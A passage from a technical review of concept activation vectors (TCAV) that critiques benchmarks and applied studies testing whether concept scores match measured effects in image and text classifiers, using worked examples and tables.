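s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

The number α is the length of the step, which they set to 10.

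The experiments to check these predictions used two networks trained on pictures whose concepts could be altered. The first detects tumours in slides of lymph node tissue. The contrast of the tumour pictures in its training set had been raised, so the network could learn contrast as a shortcut. The test changed the contrast of other pictures by 3%, which people can barely see, and recorded how the predicted probability changed. The second network classifies small pictures of clothes. In its training set, every T-shirt had a spiral texture and all other shirts had a zigzag one. The test partly blended one texture into the other, for instance by 10%.

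For each pair of pictures, they checked whether a method ranked the two in the same order as the measured changes. They also checked how well it picked out the quarter of pictures with the largest changes:

| | Contrast: finite step | Contrast: TCAV | Textures: finite step | Textures: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 92% | 45% | 64% | 53% |
| AUC for the top quarter | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

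Guessing would give 50% and 0.5. "TCAV" here means a sensitivity computed for each picture, not the count over a class.

### Why the derivative did worse

Pfau and colleagues concluded that TCAV's straight-line approximation fails even for such small changes. The results in their appendix make this hard to accept. They repeated the contrast test at one layer with other step lengths:

| Step length | Average effect on the probability | Pairs in the right order |
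|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

(The main results give 92% for a step of 10 at this layer.)

The average effect grows in proportion to the step from 0.1 to 10, as it would if the probability changed along a straight line. A step of 0.1 is so short that s(x) is practically 0.1 times the derivative of the probability, yet this step already puts 81% of pairs in the right order. Longer steps raise that figure by as much as 13 percentage points, though some of the gain may come from smaller rounding errors. Curvature in individual pictures could cancel out in the average, but it can't easily explain the gap between 81% and TCAV's 45%.

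The 45% also comes from the earliest of the four layers tested. At the other three, TCAV ordered 68%, 69% and 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% to 91% for the finite step.

A likelier cause is the quantity they computed for TCAV. They did not test this, so it is an inference from their description and tables. They describe TCAV's measure as the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient. This equals the derivative divided by the gradient's length. The division removes the factor p(1 − p), which causes the saturation in probabilities described earlier. Using the derivative of the logit instead of the probability would also avoid this factor.

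Suppose the network has two classes, and the gradient of the difference between their logits has length 2 for each of two pictures. The first picture has p = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3, so its probability changes at a rate of 0.25 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.15. The second has p = 0.99 and a cosine of 0.6, so its rate is 0.0099 × 2 × 0.6, or about 0.012. The concept has more than twelve times as much effect on the first picture, but the cosine ranks the second one higher. Ranking the pictures by the plain derivative of the probability would show how much of TCAV's poor result comes from this mismatch.

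The benchmark tests how well derivatives rank single pictures, but the TCAV score uses only the derivatives' signs, which don't depend on the gradient's length. RCAV's class score also counts only signs, so a step that raises every probability by 0.00001 gets the same score as one that raises every probability by 0.3. Pfau and colleagues found that the class score moved towards its extremes in later layers, and they attribute this to the head becoming closer to linear.

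Using a finite step still relies on the assumption that adding the concept moves the activations in the same direction for every picture. Pfau and colleagues tested this by subtracting each original picture's activations from those of its altered copy and finding the single direction that best fitted all the differences. They report that this direction reproduced 24% to 44% of the differences in the texture network, depending on the layer, and 37% to 84% in the contrast network. They attribute the weaker results on textures, where the step worked at only two layers, to this poorer fit.

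However, the printed formula for these percentages gives the part that the direction fails to reproduce, so either the formula or the label is wrong. The percentages also don't track the results closely. In the contrast network, the finite step still ordered 89% of pairs correctly at the layer where the percentage was 37%.

### The causal concept effect

To measure a concept's effect without a CAV, an analyst can compare inputs that differ only in the concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output as

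CaCE = average output given do(C = 1) − average output given do(C = 0)

The notation do(C = 1) means making the concept present and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting pictures that already show the concept, because those pictures may have other things in common. If bicycles and cars often appear together, pictures with cars will get high "bicycle" outputs even from a network that ignores cars. Editing the cars out would not change those outputs.

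Like Schrouff and colleagues two years later, they trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They varied how strongly colour went with orientation in the training data, and measured the true effect of colour by recolouring each test bar. As a baseline, they computed the average output for red bars minus the average for green ones:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Red average minus green average | TCAV score |
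|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | not given | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The baseline mostly reflects the data. In the first row, if there are equal numbers of bars in each orientation, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would therefore give a difference of 0.2.

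Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the effect, but TCAV scores and true effects are on different scales. Comparing the rows gives stronger evidence. The network in the second row ignores colour and the one in the last row relies on it heavily, yet both score 1.0. The network that ignores colour also scores higher than the two whose true effects are 0.39 and 0.47.

They suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation makes TCAV's results misleading. If the concept examples came from the same biased pictures, the CAV leaned towards orientation much further than in the earlier example with bars. In the second row, 90% of red bars are horizontal but only 10% of green ones are, so the difference of means has a component of 0.8 towards "horizontal". Choosing red and green examples with equal shares of horizontal bars would remove this component.

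They also trained a network on balanced colours and report that TCAV correctly gave colour zero importance, although a TCAV score of 0 would not show that colour was unimportant to the network.

In a second experiment, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. As the object became a better clue to the room, its true effect rose from 0.13 to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and the TCAV score rose from 0.723 to 0.944, 0.988 and 1.000. The scores are therefore in the same order as the true effects. But a stronger correlation in the training data probably raises both numbers separately. It raises the true effect by teaching the network to use the object, and the TCAV score by mixing the room into the CAV. The bars with 90% and 10% red separate these two influences, because in that case the network learned to ignore a strong correlation.

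### Generated counterfactuals

Flipping a concept in an ordinary photograph is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and generates pictures from such codes. Theirs also takes the class and the concept as inputs. In one version of their estimate, they drew a random code and generated two pictures from it, one with the concept and one without. In the other, they encoded a real picture and generated a copy with the concept flipped.

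The first version came close to the true effect. It gave 0.59 for the most strongly biased bars, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.65 for the most strongly biased rooms, where it was 0.69. The second version gave only 0.30 and 0.35 for the same bars and rooms. For the bars with 99% and 50% red, the second version gave 0.04 although the true effect was 0.39, so an analyst relying on it would have missed most of the network's dependence on colour.

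Both versions assume that the generator changes only the concept, but a generator trained on confounded pictures may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks, which they ran on coloured handwritten digits. A meaningless concept, assigned to pictures at random, should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Changing the digit should have a large effect, and they measured 0.152, where the maximum is about 0.2. They note that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

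For photographs of faces, they did not know the true effect, so they compared their estimates with those from a second generator, StarGAN, which they used to change people's hair colour. The two sets of estimates agreed well, but both generators could make the same mistake, for instance if both made faces slightly more feminine when making the hair blond.

The definition also assumes that someone could change the concept without changing any others. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. For example, changing a daytime scene to night also removes the concept "day".

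### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

With text, people can make the change themselves. Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed one aspect and kept the rest the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or absent from the review. The originals and rewrites together came to 15,089 texts. Other workers checked the edits, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

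The true effect of an edit is the difference between a language model's output for the new text and its output for the old one. Both outputs are lists of probabilities, one for each star rating. An explanation method has to predict this difference from the original review. Abraham and colleagues measured its error in three ways: by direction only (cosine distance), by size only, and by both together (ordinary distance). Lower is better throughout. These are the errors for the language model BERT with five star ratings:

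| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV's derivative | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average difference between groups of reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The matched-review baseline looks for a different review with the aspects that the edited one should have, and takes the difference between the model's two outputs. It uses no gradients or activations, yet it did better than TCAV on all three measures. TCAV's predicted directions were no better than random ones, and the same held for the three other language models tested.

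The result is weaker evidence about derivatives than it seems, because the CAV did not match the edits. Abraham and colleagues replaced the count with the derivative passed through tanh. They trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect, whether favourably or not, from reviews that don't mention it. But when an edit turns a complaint about the food into praise, both versions mention the food. If the original doesn't mention the food, the method makes the same prediction for adding praise and for adding a complaint. On average, adding praise raises BERT's predicted rating by 0.82 stars, and adding a complaint lowers it by 1.00. If the edit removes the mention, the derivative describes a step in the opposite direction to the edit.

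A CAV that points from complaints to praise would be a fairer test. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV had less information than the baselines, which were given the intended change. Another method, which repeatedly removes the concept's directions from the activations, was not given the intended change either, but its direction error was only 0.59.

The errors also suggest that TCAV predicted effects close to zero. If a method always predicted no change, its error for size alone would equal its error for size and direction together, because both would equal the size of the true effect. TCAV's two errors were 0.78 and 0.82 when the model predicted one of five star ratings, and 0.30 and 0.31 when it only had to tell good reviews from bad ones. This may explain why TCAV looked good on the two-class task, which Abraham and colleagues left open. Many edits in that task barely change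 the model's output, so a prediction of almost no change has a small error.

The benchmark assumes that the writers changed nothing else that matters to the model. For 176 edits, two people independently followed the same instruction. Most of the resulting pairs differed by at most one star in their overall rating. That disagreement is fairly small, but the effects being measured can be small too. Removing praise for the food lowered BERT's rating by less than one star on average.

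### When one change causes others

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to longer texts and larger models. They objected that restaurant reviews are short and simple, with only four concepts, and that a person's edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. They therefore specified how the concepts affect each other themselves. In their set of job applications, for example, equations determine how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience. The language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting values, an invented persona and a template. To change a concept, they set its new value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text from the same persona and template.

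Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change the education the text describes. Abraham and colleagues instead kept the other aspects fixed, and so does *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the effects of concepts on a language model's answers with the reasons the model gives. The two kinds of experiment measure different effects, and a method can predict one well and the other badly. Earlier researchers had found that asking a language model to rewrite the restaurant reviews predicted effects better than matching did. Toker and colleagues found the reverse on the new data, where the best matching method ordered the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time and rewriting did so only 49% of the time.

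The distinction also affects what counts as a faulty CAV. If the CAV for gender points partly towards education, it is wrong for measuring the effect of gender alone. It may be partly right for measuring an effect that includes what passes through education, but it is still wrong if gender and education are correlated for some other reason.

The benchmark includes GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, but it does not test TCAV's derivative. It uses CAVs only in ConceptSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to concepts. In each of the two rankings that Toker and colleagues print for ConceptSHAP, one of its top three concepts was among the true top three. The best matching method had two in one case and all three in the other. They could not apply ConceptSHAP to GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, but they could measure how GPT-4o responded to each change. In the job applications, changing race moved its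 output by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.72 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the task. These effects hold for texts that GPT-4o writes under the researchers' equations. Real applications may be worded differently and may not follow those equations.

### Removing concepts in order of importance

A deletion test changes the activations instead of the input. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe one for methods that find concepts automatically. Such methods approximate an input's activations as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by an amount:

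a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The researchers rank the concepts by estimated importance, then set their amounts to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and record the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with all the amounts at zero and adds the most important concepts first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

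Suppose the head is linear with no constant term. The first concept has a sensitivity of 2 and is present in an amount of 0.1, while the second has a sensitivity of 0.5 and is present in an amount of 3. The logit is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7.

| Ranking | At the start | After one removal | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sensitivity | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| By contribution | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

Removing concepts in order of sensitivity starts with the first concept, although the picture contains hardly any of it. The TCAV score doesn't rank the two concepts, because both score 1.0.

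Fel and colleagues proved that whenever only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer, no ranking does better on deletion or insertion than ranking concepts by the amount times the sensitivity. This product is the concept's contribution relative to a reference of zero. Four methods give this ranking: multiplying the gradient by the amount, integrated gradients, removing each concept on its own, and averaging the output over random removals. TCAV uses the derivative alone, which is not one of these methods.

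*CRAFT* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, compares TCAV with the Sobol index. In each of many trials, the researchers multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1. A concept's Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves that concept. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices made the logit fall faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. *CRAFT* attributes this to noise in the gradients, which increases further from the output.

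The choice of layer and the design of the test may matter more than noise. CRAFT normally finds its concepts in the activations after average pooling, where the head is affine. If the comparison used that layer, every TCAV score was 0 or 1, and the order of concepts with the same score was mostly arbitrary. The deletion test also favours the Sobol index, which is computed in a similar way, by shrinking concepts and measuring the output.

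The Sobol index also has a weakness, because it ignores signs. With an affine head, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Two concepts that contribute +1.5 and −2 have indices of 0.36 and 0.64. The index therefore ranks the second concept first, but removing that concept raises the logit by 2, when removing the top-ranked concept should lower it. Even so, *FACE* (2025), which presents another way to find concepts, uses the index in place of TCAV and cites CRAFT's result as the reason.

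A deletion test assumes that the listed concepts add up to the activations, and that setting a concept's amount to zero gives activations like those of a picture without that concept. CAVs that an analyst trains for stripes and dots are not guaranteed to meet these assumptions, and even automatically found concepts meet the first only roughly. In Fel and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the approximation they preferred had a relative error of 0.57, where 0 would be a perfect match. The test can therefore rank the listed concepts correctly even when they leave out a good part of what the network computed.

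## Scores reported for real models where the truth is unknown

People usually apply TCAV to networks trained on ordinary data, where nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. Readers then tend to judge a score by whether it seems plausible. This is a weak check, since a CAV that mixes several features can also give a plausible score.

### Stripes, aprons and ping-pong balls

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested two image classifiers, using all the layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3. They used relative CAVs, which separate examples of one concept from examples of the other concepts in its group. For the zebra class, they compared stripes with dots and zigzags.

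"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports that stripes had the highest score for "zebra" in every result that passed its significance test, and concludes that this confirms common sense. The score shows that a small step from the other textures towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for most zebra pictures. To conclude that the network recognizes zebras by their stripes, an analyst would also need to remove the stripes from the pictures, leaving the animal's shape and the background unchanged, and measure how far the logit falls.

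The "female" concept scored high for the class "apron". Kim and colleagues took this as confirming their suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender, although nobody had trained them on it. The score doesn't isolate gender, because the pictures of women may also differ from the comparison pictures in hair, clothing and setting. Sorting pictures by a CAV can help find such features. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, so a CAV for a kind of person can also pick up the fabric of suits. A direct check on the apron result would compare the apron logit for men and women photographed in the same aprons and kitchens.

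For "ping-pong ball", they tested four race concepts and found that one was strongly related to the class, in line with earlier research. They also observed that the race signal grew stronger towards the output. But the head after GoogLeNet's last block is affine, so if the CAVs from different runs agree, the average score there is extreme however small the effect. The rise may therefore not mean that race matters more in later layers. A more useful check would compare the logits for photographs of players who differ only in apparent race. The size of the difference matters too, since the basketball classifier described earlier had a high score for perceived race but no clear effect.

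### A sign of the wrong grade

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm labelled HMA scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with higher grades. The network often graded mild cases as grade 2, and Kim and colleagues considered the score consistent with this error. The doctor they consulted wanted HMA to matter less in the network's predictions of grade 1.

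However, a high score for grade 1 means a step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit. This does not explain why the network chooses grade 2. Suppose the step raises the grade 1 logit at a rate of 0.5 and the grade 2 logit at a rate of 1.5 in every image. The score for grade 1 is 1.0, but the step favours grade 2. If the grade 2 rate is 0.1 instead, the score for grade 1 is still 1.0, but the step favours grade 1. In the first case, removing HMA's effect on the grade 1 logit would widen the difference between the rates from 1.0 to 1.5 and could make the error more common.

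A better test would use the mild cases that the network graded as 2. The analyst would compute the sensitivity of the grade 2 logit minus the grade 1 logit, then edit the aneurysms out of the images and see whether the grade drops to 1. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* still repeats the original interpretation that TCAV identified the correct signs for some grades and that wrongly identified concepts offer a way to fix errors.

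### When layers disagree

An analyst who tests several layers may get a high score in one and a low score in another. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can ever be equivalent. Let g be the part of the network that turns the first layer's activations into the second's. They call two CAVs consistent if

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every input's activations a. Because v₂ is the same for every input, the slope of g must be the same at a and at a + v₁. A weighted sum meets this condition, but a ReLU does not. A step of 1 changes its output by 1 if it starts at 2, and by 0 if it starts at −2.

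They then measured the difference between the two sides of the equation for "striped" CAVs in a ResNet-50, using steps of about 1% of the typical size of the activations. The difference was smaller than for random CAVs but never zero, even when they searched for the best possible v₂. They suggest CAVs in different layers represent different parts of a concept. The pictures they generated to match their "car" CAVs showed box-like shapes for the earlier layers and recognizable sections of cars for the later ones.

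Two CAVs can fail this condition and still give the same TCAV score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Different scores are therefore better evidence of disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on Elements, a dataset of generated images, each with four coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in the second-to-last block but no clear effect in earlier ones.

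To measure how common this is, they counted the share of layers in which a concept scores above the average for random CAVs:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 over 690 pairs of class and concept in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 pairs in the ResNet-50. Coin flips would average about 0.27 for the eight layers tested in the ResNet-50, so the layers agreed far more often than they would by chance. But 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs had a consistency of 0.5 or less, meaning at least two of the eight layers disagreed with the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether the pair they chose is one of these.

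*GCAV* (2025) proposes a single concept vector for all layers and reports scores that vary less from layer to layer. It measures this variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, a ratio that depends on which way round the analyst names the concept. Scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for "stripes against dots" have a relative variation of 0.09. Reversing the same CAVs to represent "dots against stripes" gives scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with a relative variation of 0.82. Scores that vary less could also all share the same error.

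### Related concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues also used Elements to study how CAVs mix concepts. They trained two networks to detect striped triangles, one on pictures in which colours and shapes were unrelated and the other on pictures in which only triangles could be red. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the second, "red" did too.

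They argue that the second network probably did not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. But red was a perfect sign of a triangle in the training pictures, so the network could have treated it as extra evidence and still recognized triangles of other colours. Recolouring the red triangles, or showing the network red squares, would test this.

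The CAVs became more alike as the concepts became more closely linked. When red and triangle appeared only together, their CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept. The CAVs for different colours pointed partly away from each other, so moving towards red also meant moving away from blue and green.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. In a layer whose activations form a grid, the CAV has a part for each position, and a longer part gives its position more weight in the sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on stripes that appeared only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV had high scores, while the right-hand CAV's scores often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Even ordinary "striped" CAVs weighted positions unevenly. The pattern differed for each random set but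 averaged out over many runs.

They recommend testing several layers, checking that the similarities between CAVs make sense, and plotting the weight at each position. They tried this on a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. Classifiers trained to separate images of a medical concept from random skin images were only 50–65% accurate. Replacing the random images with images that lacked the concept raised this to 60–75%. With either set, the scores looked convincing because irregular features, which doctors regard as warning signs, scored high for melanoma in most layers.

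This result is doubtful because, with the second kind of set, the CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful scores. Checking only whether the scores matched medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

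They also found that rulers had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the last block, and called the result inconclusive. In a standard ResNet-50, the head after the last block is affine, and they had left layers followed by an affine head out of their ImageNet tests. They were therefore comparing two different kinds of score.

### Agreement with the penultimate layer

Aslam and colleagues make the opposite choice and recommend the penultimate layer, where the head is affine, as a fast substitute for the layers just before it. They measure how well two layers agree as

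agreement = 1 − average of |score in one layer − score in the other|

where the average runs over the concepts. They tested 50 combinations of class and concept and report that agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. These are the results for ResNet-50 with the difference of means:

| Blocks before average pooling | Faces | Skin images | Generated shapes | Stripes in ImageNet animals |
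|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 |

Across all three image networks and five layers, 45 of the 60 figures exceed 0.75. The last column is a serious exception. An agreement of 0.244 means the scores differ by 0.756 on average, so the two layers give nearly opposite results. Nicolson and colleagues also found that later layers differed from earlier ones for stripes in the same type of network.

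The two scores in the first row must be identical if the examples are the same, so the row provides no real evidence of agreement. The head is affine both before and after average pooling, so with a difference of means, both sensitivities equal the same difference between average logits. This also applies to the last block of Inception-v3. Without these eight figures, 37 of 52 exceed 0.75.

The measure also needs a baseline, because layers can agree by chance. If 90% of concepts scored 1 in each layer and the rest scored 0, with no connection between the layers, the agreement would still be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A comparison with sets of random pictures would show how much of the agreement comes from the concepts, but Aslam and colleagues do not report the agreement for such sets.

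Even real agreement between layers would not show that the scores are correct. At the penultimate layer, every CAV gives a score of 0 or 1, including one that represents the wrong thing. The CAVs for both layers usually come from the same example pictures, so they can share the same mistake. In the earlier necktie example, both CAVs could point partly towards "man", and the two layers' scores could agree perfectly even if the network ignored neckties.

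Aslam and colleagues found that support vector machines gave higher agreement on ImageNet, and recommend using them there. The recommendation assumes that higher agreement is a sign of a better CAV. An analyst could test this by comparing both kinds of CAV with the effect of editing stripes out of the pictures.

### Recent applied studies

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025), Storås, Dreyer and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They used 20 pairs of example sets at the last convolutional layer. "Polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in every run, while "instrument" was not significant. The head after this layer is normally affine, so each run could only score 0 or 1.

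They then pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, and accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967, so the edit made the network more likely to answer "normal". The network probably responds to instruments, but some of the fall could come from instruments that covered the disease. Pasting in patches of the same shape would help to measure this.

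Storås and colleagues suggest that the CAV may not have captured the concept's direction well. Their other results suggest a more specific explanation, that a single CAV for all instruments could average out opposite effects. Another method linked instruments in some images to "normal", but linked those marked with the number 20 to "abnormal". Three of the five doctors they consulted liked the TCAV plots, and the scores seemed to match the doctors' expectations, although the plots did not show the network's response to instruments.

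Rahman and colleagues compared TCAV with image editing in their 2026 audit of melanoma classifiers. They trained an image generator with a separate control for each of seven medical concepts, then measured how a classifier's logit changed as they turned each control up. To test both methods, they trained 16 networks to detect one known concept each, using pairs of images matched on the other six. Image editing identified the right concept in all 16 networks. TCAV identified it in 11 and failed on all four vision transformers.

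Rahman and colleagues trained another network to detect a blue-white veil, but the images labelled as having more veil differed mainly in their blood vessels. TCAV wrongly ranked "veil" first because its example pictures came from the same faulty labels. The edits showed that the network responded much more to the control for blood vessels.

The TCAV results also depended heavily on the training run. Between networks with the same architecture but different random starting points, the rank correlation of TCAV scores averaged 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the effects of the edits. The edits also showed how large an effect was. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by an average of 3.12. But the pigmentation control also changed the veil, so this is not the effect of pigmentation alone.

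In the text part of their study, Aslam and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. With difference-of-means CAVs, five earlier layers agreed perfectly with the penultimate one. The concept examples for "insult" and "obscene" were Wikipedia comments, but the comparison examples were tweets, so the CAVs may also represent the difference between the two websites. Using harmless Wikipedia comments for comparison would remove this difference, and deleting the insult from a comment would test the network's response directly.

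Some researchers still interpret the count as the size of a concept's effect. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* interprets TCAV scores for a model that detects weak heart pumping as the "degree of positive impact" of each concept. Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, instead plotted the sensitivity for each aerial image in networks that predict income and quality of life. They concluded that adding vegetation raises predicted income most in rich areas. But they rescaled the positive and negative values separately, so readers cannot compare the sizes of positive and negative effects.

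Only two of the five studies below changed the concept in the images, and in both, the edits revealed responses that TCAV missed:

| Study | Size of the sensitivities | Comparison with chance | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues, melanoma | no | random CAVs | no |
| Obadic and colleagues | yes, rescaled | no | no |
| Storås and colleagues | no | significance test over 20 pairs of sets | pasted instruments |
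| Aslam and colleagues | no | t-test over 30 CAVs | no |
| Rahman and colleagues | only for the edits | random CAVs | generated images |
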